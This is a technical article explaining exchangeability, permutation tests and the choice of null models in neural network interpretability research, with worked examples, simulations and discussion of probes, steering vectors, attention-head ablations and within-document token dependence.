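# Exchangeability and its violations in null models for neural network interpretability

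## What a null comparison requires

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs, by measuring and altering their internal values. Its results are usually scores, such as how accurately a simple classifier recovers a fact from those values, or how far the output shifts when a researcher overwrites part of the computation. Such a score means little alone, so researchers compute the same score for a randomised counterpart, such as a classifier trained on shuffled labels, a random direction in place of the chosen one, or an untrained network, and check whether the real score stands out.

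A null model is a procedure for generating counterparts to the real object. The counterparts' scores approximate the null distribution, which is the distribution the score would have if the null hypothesis (usually that nothing of interest is going on) were true. Comparing the real object's score with theirs gives a p-value, which can be trusted only if the real object and its counterparts are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Roughly, this means that if the null hypothesis were true, someone given all the scores without labels could do no better than chance at picking out the real object's score.

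### The objects that researchers test

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers called the token's hidden state, or activation. Inside each layer, parallel units called attention heads move information between token positions. Researchers can describe what some heads do. For example, induction heads find an earlier stretch of text that matches the current one and copy the token that came next. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) lists induction heads among the standard objects of analysis.

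A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from hidden states. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, hidden states are the most common target for probes. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

Patching tests more directly whether the network uses an activation. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with the corresponding one from another input, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher can put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks, or a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what recovers. The target may be a whole layer or a single component. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) concentrates on attention heads because earlier work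 found that they capture relations between the people and things a text mentions.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states during a run to change behaviour. Researchers usually build one by subtracting activations under one condition from activations under a contrasting condition. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which studies how language models process positive and negative tone, combines steering with patching. It uses patching to identify the layer that matters most and builds the steering vector from the hidden states at that layer.

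### Exchangeability and the wider condition

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. A researcher who rejects the hypothesis at p ≤ .05 then has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a hypothesis that is false. A test can be valid and have no power, as when it never rejects any hypothesis.

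Exchangeability is the property that makes a null comparison valid. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, the reordered list (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ). Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

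Exchangeable quantities must share a distribution but need not be independent. Angelopoulos and his co-authors give the example of two binary variables that equal (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables does not change their joint distribution, so they are exchangeable, yet a 0 in the first raises the probability of a 1 in the second from 1/2 to 3/4. Exchangeability rules out dependence that varies with position, which is why neighbouring tokens in a document can violate this condition.

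The argument for permutations also works for other transformations of the data. Let G be a group of transformations, meaning that it contains the identity (the transformation that does nothing), every member has an inverse in G, and applying any two members in turn is equivalent to applying a single member of G. The general condition is that, under the null hypothesis, the data X and the transformed data gX have the same distribution for every g in G. Exchangeability is the case where G is the set of all reorderings. Hemerik points out that a slightly weaker condition is enough, since only the joint distribution of the test statistics has to be unchanged, not that of the data.

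Sign flips also form a group. In 1935, Ronald Fisher applied them to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised in each pair. If the method of fertilisation makes no difference, the height difference within a pair is as likely to be +3 inches as −3, so the analyst can flip the sign of any pair. Hemerik works through six of the pairs, which allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Of these, 44 give a total at least as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 44/64, or .69. The test requires the differences to be independent and each symmetric about its mean, but they need not be normally distributed or have equal variances.

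Rotations are a third group. A distribution is invariant under rotation if it is the same in every direction, which is a strong assumption to make about hidden states. Hemerik notes that tests based on rotations need more assumptions than tests based on sign flips.

### From symmetry to a p-value

The path from the symmetry to a valid p-value has four steps.

1. Fix a statistic T whose large values count against the null hypothesis. Compute it on the real data X, then draw B transformations at random from the group and compute it on each transformed copy.
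2. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. Consider all the datasets that the group can make out of X, a collection that mathematicians call the orbit. Every dataset in the orbit generates the same orbit, and X has the same distribution as any transformed copy, so the real data are equally likely to be any member. Given the orbit, the real data are one more random draw from it, exactly like the B copies.
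3. The B + 1 values of T are therefore exchangeable. Barring ties, the real value is equally likely to rank first, second, or anywhere down to last. Write b for the number of randomised values at least as large as the real one. Then b takes each of the values 0, 1, …, B with probability 1/(B + 1).
4. The probability that b is k or less is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Putting the observed b in place of k gives the p-value, p = (1 + b)/(B + 1). It comes out at or below any threshold α with probability at most α, and ties can only push it upwards.

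The argument in terms of orbits comes from Hemerik and Goeman (2014), who observe in *Exact testing with random permutations* that earlier proofs left out the group structure. This omission matters in practice because several published analyses used "balanced" permutations, which relabel exactly half of the cases as controls and half of the controls as cases. These permutations do not form a group, because two in succession can restore the original arrangement, which is not itself balanced. Every randomised copy is then equally far from the real data, while the copies are at varying distances from one another. The real data therefore stand out even when the null hypothesis is true, and the test rejects too often.

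The 1 in the formula counts the real statistic as one of the B + 1 draws. Many analysts leave it out and report b/B, reasoning that this fraction estimates the "true" p-value without bias. Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculated in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the false-positive rate at threshold α is then (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 draws and a threshold of .05, the rate is 2/21, or about .095, nearly double the threshold.

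The problem gets worse when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have b = 0 and so a reported p-value of exactly zero, which correction for multiple testing leaves unchanged. The same problem can arise when a researcher tests every attention head or neuron in a large network.

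With the 1 included, the smallest p-value that B draws can give is 1/(B + 1), however extreme the real object is. Twenty draws cannot give less than 1/21, about .048, and a p-value of .05 requires at least 19. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares deleting a chosen direction from hidden states with deleting random directions at the same layer. It uses 500 random directions, so its smallest possible p-value is about .002. The paper corrects for eight primary tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and reports corrected values of .02 or lower. With 100 random directions, no corrected value could have been below 8/101, about .08, and the same effects would have counted as non-significant.

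Even when there are enough draws for a significant result to be possible, using few of them reduces power, because the result depends heavily on which transformations are drawn. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) gives 100 to 5,000 draws as the common range for tests at the 5% level.

### Eight activations, worked by hand

Take eight sentences, four with the label "false" and four without it. A researcher has a candidate direction from earlier data and measures how far each sentence's hidden state extends along it. The labelled sentences score 9, 7, 6 and 4; the others score 5, 3, 2 and 1. The statistic is the sum of the labelled scores, here 26. (The group sizes and the overall total are fixed, so the difference in means would order the arrangements identically.)

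If the label is unrelated to the scores, any four of the eight items could have carried it. Eight items have 40,320 orderings, but reordering items within a group doesn't change its sum, so there are only 70 distinct ways to assign the label.

| Scores that carry the label | Sum | Arrangements with a sum at least this large | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 5 | 27 | 1 | 1/70 ≈ .014 |
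| 9, 7, 6, 4 (observed) | 26 | 2 | 2/70 ≈ .029 |
| 9, 7, 6, 3 or 9, 7, 5, 4 | 25 | 4 | 4/70 ≈ .057 |

The list already includes the real arrangement, so we don't add 1 to the count. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, which occurs when the two groups are perfectly separated. A wider gap between the groups would not lower it.

The test statistic has to include every step in which the researcher used the labels. If the researcher had fitted the direction on these same eight sentences, the test would have to refit it for each of the 70 arrangements. *Excess Separability* (2026), on using probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, measured the effect of skipping this step. In simulations where the null hypothesis was true, resampling the items while keeping the fitted probe fixed rejected it between 3.0% and 8.7% of the time, depending on the setting.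 Permuting the labels and refitting the probe kept the rejection rate between 2.0% and 2.5%.

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that all eight scores come from one distribution. This hypothesis is stronger than equality of the two groups' means. It is also false when the means are equal but the spreads differ, so a small p-value alone does not show that the means differ. When the spreads differ, Hemerik suggests a permutation test on the Welch statistic, which scales the difference in means by each group's own variance, or a bootstrap, which resamples each group separately after subtracting its mean.

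### Exchangeability by design and by assumption

In Fisher's "Lady Tasting Tea" experiment, a woman claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had been poured first. She received eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and had to pick out the four with milk first. If she were guessing, she would get all four right with probability 1/70, and at least three right with probability 17/70, or about .24.

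The arithmetic is the same as for the eight activations, but the justification differs. Fisher's experimenter chose the order of the cups at random, so the woman's chance of a perfect score would have been 1/70 whatever her habits, even if she always named the first four cups. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) shows that this reasoning does not require a group of permutations, because the design itself makes every order equally likely whatever she answers. The eight sentences came with their labels rather than being assigned them at random, so if the false ones also tend to be longer, the scores may differ for that reason alone.

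Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, propose separate names for tests on randomised and non-randomised data. A randomisation test relies on a physical act of randomising, whereas a quasi-randomisation test runs the same computation without one, so its validity depends on an assumption that may turn out to be false.

Their main illustration is a trial in a Melbourne hospital, where six wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services one after another. Only the order of the wards was randomised. Permuting this order across its 720 possibilities gave a p-value of .083 for the plain difference in (log) length of stay. Permuting the patients' months of admission, or their wards, gave p-values that round to .0000. Neither had been randomised, and shuffling either is doubtful because some illnesses are seasonal and the wards had different specialties.

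Part of the gap reflects the coarseness of a design with six wards, but the confidence intervals suggest a more serious problem. Shuffling months put the effect between 0.13 and 0.24, while shuffling wards put it between 0.30 and 0.42. These intervals do not overlap, even though the data and the statistic were the same. Adjusting for ward lowered the randomisation test's p-value to .0042, so the trial did contain evidence of an effect, but the shuffles of unrandomised variables had overstated how clearly the unadjusted difference showed it.

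Most null comparisons in interpretability assume exchangeability rather than secure it by design. Zhang and Zhao distinguish randomness that comes from nature, from the experimenter, and from the analyst afterwards. Drawing 500 random directions by computer is the analyst's kind. It makes the 500 exchangeable with one another, but the real direction came out of a fitting procedure and is exchangeable with them only if the null hypothesis says that it behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. In some experiments a researcher can secure exchangeability by design, for example by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to add the steering vector. That supports a claim that the vector has an effect on those prompts, but not a claim of specificity, that comparable vectors would lack the effect, because the researcher did not choose the vector at random.

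A test can still roughly control false positives when its assumptions are slightly violated. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, construct weighted permutation tests for regression whose false-positive guarantee loosens gradually as the noise departs from the assumed symmetry. They measure the departure by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The noise is unobserved, so researchers have to judge the size of the violation from what they know about how the data arose.

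### Wrong error rate, uninteresting hypothesis, low power

Three faults can spoil a null comparison, and each needs its own remedy.

When exchangeability fails, a test can reject true null hypotheses more often than its threshold allows. *Excess Separability* reports a simulation in which the false-positive rate was .217 when a probe's baseline used half as many items as the comparison, and .067 when the numbers were equal. Probe accuracy depends on sample size, so the baseline and comparison accuracies were not exchangeable when the numbers differed. Collecting more random draws would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

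A test can also have the right error rate but address a hypothesis that nobody believed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict emotion. That result came from an inflated error rate, and correcting for the number of tests removes it. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder problem, because effects can be large relative to chance but unremarkable compared with those in a network with random weights. For example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. Rejecting the hypothesis that a probe performs at chance can therefore be correct without showing anything about what the network learned in training.

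The choice of null model determines which hypothesis is tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets evidence standards for claims about how models explain themselves, uses two null models for this reason. Directions refitted to shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect. Random directions with the same covariance as real activations test whether any typical direction would produce it. Because these hypotheses differ, a direction can pass one comparison and fail the other.

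The remaining fault is low power. The test is valid and the hypothesis worth testing, but the randomised objects resemble the real one so closely that the test would seldom detect a genuine effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) found this risk in a null model for steering vectors that flips the sign of each contrast pair at random before averaging. The rebuilt directions can keep much of the original's orientation, and therefore much of its effect. *SteerCheck* adds that this overlap does not by itself make the randomisation invalid. However, a non-significant result may then show only that the researcher compared a steering vector with near-copies of itself.

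## The competing views on what a result should be compared with

Researchers disagree about which randomised counterpart a result should be compared with. Five views recur in the literature, each with its own null hypothesis. As a running example, suppose a researcher tries every layer of a language model and finds one where adding a certain direction to the hidden states makes the model decline to answer more often. The researcher then wants to claim that this direction controls whether the model declines.

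### Random objects of the same size

The simplest comparison is with random vectors of the same length. Adding any large vector to the hidden states can disturb a model, which might then decline to answer only because it is working badly. If the random vectors do not make the model decline, that explanation looks unlikely.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) argue this way in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They use "abstention" to mean a model withholding an answer, whether because the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be harmful. For each cause, they build a direction from pairs of questions that share a template and differ in the phrase that should trigger abstention. Their control is an isotropic random direction, which they generate by drawing every coordinate from a standard normal distribution and scaling the result to unit length.

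The main model Itai and colleagues use has hidden states with 2,560 dimensions, so the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of about 1/√2560, or 0.02. They consider this near-orthogonality an advantage of the control, since a random direction contains almost nothing of the real one and matches it only in size. The null hypothesis is that the chosen direction's effect comes from the same distribution as the effects of isotropic random directions of the same length.

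*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, applies the same idea to attention heads. It switches off the k heads most sensitive to a problem's content, or the k most sensitive to its abstract form, and compares the damage with that from switching off k other heads picked at random. The null hypothesis is that the chosen set behaves like a random set of k heads.

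This comparison takes little compute, and the researcher does not have to decide in advance which other properties of a direction or head might matter. If a direction does no better than random vectors, there is little reason to name it after a concept.

Passing a test can show less than it seems to, especially when the researcher chose the heads for their effect. Suppose the researcher ranks heads by how much damage removing them does on half of the data, then compares the top five with random heads on the other half. Removing the top five will tend to do more damage whenever some heads are consistently more important than others, for whatever reason. The test is valid, but it rejects a null hypothesis that few people would have believed.

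### Counterparts matched on everything but the claim

On the second view, the counterpart must share every property of the real object except the one the researcher claims is responsible for the result. A random direction differs from a fitted one in more than its meaning. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a network may respond strongly to movement along one direction and hardly at all along another. Two vectors of equal length can therefore perturb the network by very different amounts.

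*SteerCheck* defines the dose as the change a push causes in the model's output on unrelated text. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small push of size c along a unit direction v, the KL divergence is about ½c²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Pushes of the same length have the same c but can differ in vᵀFv. If vᵀFv is a hundred times smaller for a random direction than for the real one, the random direction changes the output on unrelated text a hundredth as much, and would have to be ten times longer to match. *SteerCheck* therefore adjusts each direction's length until the KL divergence on neutral prompts is the same. The directions can still differ in how well they line up with the behaviour.

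*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compares steering vectors with three controls. Random vectors of the same length control for the size of the perturbation, vectors built from shuffled labels control for the construction procedure, and vectors matched on off-target KL divergence control for general disruption.

Studies of attention heads usually match heads by layer first. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether the heads that matter when a model agrees with a user's mistake are also the heads that matter when it lies. If important heads for any task cluster in certain layers, the two sets will overlap more than randomly scattered sets would, even if the tasks have nothing else in common. The paper therefore shuffles the "important" labels only within each layer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, similarly replaces each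 chosen head with another from the same layer.

*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for estimates of how a network works inside, matches control heads more closely to the chosen heads. Each control comes from the same layer as the chosen head and from the group that shares its keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can attend to and copy. The controls are also similar in how selectively they attend and how large their outputs are. The benchmark does not match on causal effect, because that would remove the difference the comparison is meant to detect.

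Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, state the principle most explicitly. They group a network's features (units from a learned decomposition of its activations) by concept and test whether swapping one concept's features for another's redirects the answer. Their random sets have the same number of features in each layer but come from outside every concept group, so that only alignment with the concept varies. A second control picks features by their influence on the output, regardless of concept label, to test whether any sufficiently influential features would have worked.

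The null hypothesis is that the named object is exchangeable with others that have the same matched properties. It is not always clear which properties to match. A head might do its job partly by producing large outputs, and matching on output size would then remove some of the effect under study. Very close matching also reduces statistical power, as with the sign-flipped steering vectors in *SteerCheck*, which were nearly identical to the original.

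### The whole procedure rerun on relabelled data

Both comparisons so far take the finished direction or set of heads as given. But the researcher in the running example tried every layer and reported the best. Statisticians call it double dipping when someone uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for handling the problem, traces warnings about it to the 1940s.

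Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, works through the problem for studies that predict people's health from wearable sensors and smartphones. The same reasoning applies to probes. An analyst tries several prediction methods, keeps the best, and reports its score. Shuffling the labels can then produce two different null distributions:

- The fixed-pipeline null refits only the winning method on each shuffled dataset.
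- The selection-aware null repeats the entire search on each shuffled dataset and records the score of whichever method wins there.

The fixed-pipeline null makes results look better because a search selects for luck as well as for good methods. Even when the labels are unrelated to the data, the best of eight methods will usually outscore one method chosen in advance. The real score comes from a search and the shuffled scores do not, so the scores are not exchangeable even if the labels are. If the eight methods' scores were independent, the chance of at least one beating its own 5% threshold by luck would be 1 − .95⁸, or about 34%. Methods trained on the same data give correlated scores, which usually makes the inflation smaller.

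Alve simulated 40 people whose labels had no relation to their measurements. With eight candidate methods, the fixed-pipeline test had a false-positive rate of 24% at a nominal 5%, against 4% for the selection-aware test. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the null scores from .667 to .719, on a scale from 0 to 1 where .5 is chance. With one candidate, the two tests gave identical results because there was nothing to select. Each setting used only 25 to 30 simulated datasets, so the rates are rough, but the gap is in the direction expected from the argument above.

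The rule that a test must repeat every step that uses the labels therefore also applies to the search. Alve extends it to steps that are easy to overlook, such as dividing people into cross-validation groups so that each has a similar mix of labels.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply the same rule to measures of similarity between neural networks. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Under the null hypothesis, the expected maximum over M pairs can exceed the average by order √(log M), so deeper networks can look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues shuffle which inputs go together and recompute the maximum after each shuffle. They use the same shuffle in every layer to preserve the correlations between layers,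 so the shuffled maxima reflect how much the original search could raise the reported similarity by chance.

Searches inside a single network raise the same issue. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies how a language model represents demographic identity, looks for the best of 1,089 candidate locations and compares its score with the best score under shuffled labels. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels at random within matched pairs and selects the components again each time. It runs the test only if the selection data and the evaluation data each contain at least eight distinct pairs, and otherwise records the result as not testable.

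The null hypothesis in all these cases is that the labels are exchangeable given the activations, so that no layer or component in the search has any real association with them. Rejecting it shows that at least one layer or component is associated with the labels, but not that the association is strongest in the winning layer.

Testing on fresh data can also correct for selection. Huang chooses heads on half of the examples and tests them on the other half. Raj fixes the layer and the steering strength before looking at the test data, and never reselects after a failure. Splitting the data often takes less compute than repeating a long search thousands of times, but it leaves fewer examples for the test, and the selected heads may depend on the split. Rerunning the final procedure cannot correct for choices that the researcher made while developing it and looking at earlier results. Alve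 recommends preregistration or an entirely new sample to deal with those choices.

### An untrained network

Shuffling labels breaks any link between the labels and the activations, but such a link can exist even in an untrained network. A network with random weights still passes a scrambled version of a film review's words into its hidden states, so a probe can recover some of the sentiment from them.

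*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a trained network's result with results from the same architecture under random weights. The researcher runs the entire interpretability method on each of B randomised networks, scores how well each resulting explanation fits, and ranks the trained network's score among theirs. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the randomised networks. The argument for this comparison is that an explanation that fits equally well without training cannot be evidence of anything the network learned.

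The researcher still has to choose what to randomise. Randomising every weight tests whether training as a whole raised the score. Randomising only the later layers, while keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for each token before its first layer), tests whether those layers add anything to the embeddings. The paper's framework also allows random rotations of the hidden states and includes ordinary label shuffling as another special case.

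Comparison with untrained networks suits probes better than steering. An untrained language model produces noise, so in the running example it would have no tendency to decline that a direction could change. Even for a probe, a higher score on the trained network than on untrained ones shows only that training made the property easier to read, not that the network uses it.

### A null test as a low bar

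*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar". Its deeper concern is identifiability, or whether the available data can single out one explanation. Formally, a statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions of the data.

Networks often have redundant parts, which makes identifiability hard. If two separate pathways can each produce a behaviour, a circuit (a subset of components meant to account for the behaviour) that contains only the first pathway would fit well, and so would one that contains only the second. Both could beat random circuits and untrained networks, and the p-values from those tests could not be used to choose between them. The paper points out that the effect of a specified intervention on a component is well defined, but that a large effect does not establish that the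 mechanism is located there.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure error. The problem is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. The paper also recommends reporting confidence sets of explanations, which will be large when many explanations fit about equally well.

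Others who regard a null test as insufficient put more weight on positive controls, objects the researcher already knows have the property. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, argues that if a positive control scores below the null distribution, the measurement at that position cannot be trusted. A low score for some other direction is then no evidence that the direction lacks the property. *SteerCheck* similarly includes steering from English into French, because a failed test is hard to interpret until something has passed it.

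The hypothesis here is about the measurement. Under it, an object that has the property would score no higher than the randomised ones. Unless the researcher can reject this hypothesis, a non-significant result for a new direction is uninformative. Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating power before running the experiment.

Effect sizes matter too, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that a direction raise the probability of its target concept relative to a control concept, that the control concept's direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. It reports how many concepts pass, but its main measure is the average size of the shift.

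Huang places claims about components on a ladder with five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Beating random and layer-matched heads on new data reaches only the third rung, intervention effect. Huang also describes a coding error that a comparison with random heads could easily miss. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on, so code that zeroes a slice of the layer's final output removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. If the researcher runs the same code on the random heads, the comparison may be valid, but it compares arbitrary slices of the output rather than heads.

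### Where the views part

The four kinds of null comparison differ in what they treat as exchangeable and in what they hold fixed.

| Comparison | What it treats as exchangeable | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random objects of the same size | The chosen direction or head set and random draws | The network, the data, and the vector's length or the number of heads |
| Matched counterparts | The chosen object and others with the same matched properties | The same, plus properties such as layer, covariance or effect on unrelated text |
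| Procedure rerun on relabelled data | The possible assignments of labels to examples | The network, its activations and the rules of the search |
| Untrained network | The trained network and networks with random weights | The architecture, the data, the labels and the interpretability method |

Researchers can sometimes assign labels at random, but the direction, attention heads or trained weights they study are not random draws. A p-value from any comparison other than relabelling is therefore best read as a measure of how unusual the studied object is within a reference population the researcher chose.

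The way a researcher samples that population can introduce further errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* excludes the chosen heads from its random sets, and Huang does the same for layer-matched sets so that no head serves as its own control. This makes every control set disjoint from the chosen set, while the control sets can overlap one another. Balanced permutations have the same flaw. The distortion is small when the chosen set is a small fraction of the available heads. If it contains half of them, every control set is the same remaining half, and even a randomly chosen set would have about a 50% chance of beating all its controls.

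The views also conflict over what to hold fixed. In the running example, a researcher who matches on layer would draw every control direction at the winning layer. Someone who wants to rerun the whole procedure would object that the layer is itself a result of the search. The researcher can satisfy both demands by trying each random direction at every layer and keeping its best result, as with the real direction. This takes more computation, and it still doesn't settle which properties the random directions should share with the real one.

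The last disagreement is over whether a valid test answers the researcher's question. Itai and colleagues asked whether any perturbation of similar size would have the same effect, and comparing with random directions tests this directly. The claim that a direction controls whether a model declines is stronger. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* warns that rejecting its null hypothesis does not prove that the mechanism is unique, even though it repeats its selection step. A second direction, built from different prompts, might pass the same tests.

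## Shuffled labels, tokens and hidden states

A test that shuffles labels assumes that every assignment of labels to examples is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Whether this is true depends on what the researcher counts as one example. With one hidden state per token, 100 documents can yield 5,000 labelled vectors. Shuffling their labels freely often gives a null distribution that is too narrow, because tokens from the same document resemble one another.

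### Why tokens from one text are dependent

Tokens in the same document share a topic and style, and the same words recur. Attention makes the tokens' hidden states more alike by copying information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the hidden state of the fortieth token depends on the 39 before it. Networks also encode position, so hidden states near the start of a text can differ systematically from those near its end.

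Separate texts can depend on one another too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples can make a model misbehave more widely. Several answers to one prompt share the prompt's difficulty, topic and influence on the model, so the paper groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them. It computes its statistics within each group before comparing groups. In one set of measurements, 195 prompt records come from only 75 distinct prompts. Attention heads in one layer also depend on one another because they read the same inputs, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles its head labels only within layers.

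### The design effect

Suppose each document contributes m tokens, each token's score has variance σ², and any two tokens from the same document have correlation r. The variance of a document's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

If a document has m tokens, each with variance σ² and with correlation r between any two, the variance of their sum is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r). With independent tokens it would be mσ². The ratio between the two, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect. If every token in a document carries the same label, the variance of the difference between the labelled and unlabelled means is larger by this factor than it would be with independent tokens. Shuffling labels freely across tokens scatters each document's tokens across both groups, so the shuffled differences vary about as much as they would if all the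 tokens were independent.

In a dataset of 100 documents with 50 tokens each, where labels are constant within a document and r = .2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × .2 = 10.8. The 5,000 tokens therefore contain about as much information as 463 independent ones. The real difference has a standard deviation √10.8, or about 3.3, times that of the shuffled differences. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the real difference is more than 1.96 shuffled standard deviations from zero, which is only about 0.6 of its own standard deviations. If the real difference is normally distributed around zero, the test rejects about 55% of the time.

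| Tokens per document | r | Design effect | Effective observations | False-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .01 | 1.49 | 3,356 | 11% |
| 50 | .05 | 3.45 | 1,449 | 29% |
| 50 | .2 | 10.8 | 463 | 55% |
| 500 | .2 | 100.8 | 496 | 85% |

Even a correlation of .01 between tokens in the same document doubles the false-positive rate. Longer documents raise the rate further while adding almost no information. With r = .2, 100 documents of any length provide at most as much information as 100/.2 = 500 independent tokens.

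Alve found rates in the same range by simulating people who each contributed 8 to 30 windows of sensor data and had a single health label. With no real effect, a test that treated every window as independent rejected the null hypothesis in 70–80% of simulated datasets at a nominal 5% level. Resampling windows did no better, and adding people did not help.

The inflation requires both the scores and the labels to cluster by document. If exactly half of each document's tokens carry the label, any amount the document adds to all its tokens' scores cancels out of the difference, and the factor becomes 1 − r. With r = .2, free shuffling then rejects a true null hypothesis only about 3% of the time, and the test loses some power.

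### Moving whole documents

When observations depend on one another, the usual fix is to shuffle them only in ways that preserve the dependence. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) uses exchangeability blocks, which are groups of dependent observations that the analyst either moves as a unit or shuffles only internally. Blocks can contain smaller blocks, such as sentences within documents within websites. The analyst has to know which observations depend on one another, but not how strongly.

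When each document has one label, the natural choice is to shuffle labels between whole documents. Winkler and colleagues allow blocks to be swapped only if they have the same size and internal covariance structure, which documents rarely do. Alve avoids this requirement by keeping each person's windows in place and reassigning only the person's label. The test then assumes that labels are exchangeable across people given everything measured about them, including how many windows they have.

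In Alve's simulations, shuffling labels between people reduced the false-positive rate to between 2.5% and 10%. The 10% rate came from the smallest group, which had 20 people, and its confidence interval of 3% to 24% includes the nominal 5%.

### Shuffling within templates

Interpretability researchers often write prompts from templates, such as one that asks the same question about a real and an invented city. Prompts from one template share most of their words, so the template is a natural block. If each template supplies one labelled and one unlabelled prompt, the researcher can swap which of the two is labelled, which controls for anything they share. This assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the two prompts don't differ systematically in any way that affects the score.

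Shuffling labels only within blocks reduces the number of possible arrangements. Twenty pairs still allow 2²⁰, just over a million, which is plenty, but with four pairs there are only 16, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or .0625, however many tokens each prompt contains. Within-block shuffling is also useless when the label never varies inside a block, because every shuffle reproduces the original data.

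*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies within-group shuffling to single tokens. It trains probes to recognise categories of words from the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. A probe could succeed by detecting how common or long a word is, so the paper shuffles category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, vector size, spacing and type. It uses 20 shuffles, barely enough for significance at the 5% level, and treats the result as a check for such confounds.

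Shuffling within separate templates satisfies the group condition, but other restrictions may not. If each label may move at most ten positions along a text, two moves in succession can carry it 20 positions, so the permitted moves do not form a group. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) shows that tests with such limits can reject far too often even when the data are fully exchangeable. The paper's solution is to build each copy from two successive permutations, each limited to half the permitted distance, so that the combined move stays within the original limit.

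### Shifting labels along a text

Even shuffling labels within a document may violate exchangeability when the labels change from clause to clause, as sentiment can, because neighbouring tokens are more alike than distant ones. Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons whose activity drifts slowly during an experiment.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined claims that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode how much reward an animal expects from each of two actions. The standard method regresses a neuron's activity on the two expected rewards and counts the neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this method to 20,000 simulated neurons whose activity drifted at random and had no connection with the task, it classified 42% as encoding an expected reward,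 compared with slightly under 10% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an expected reward, so the count could not distinguish the two populations.

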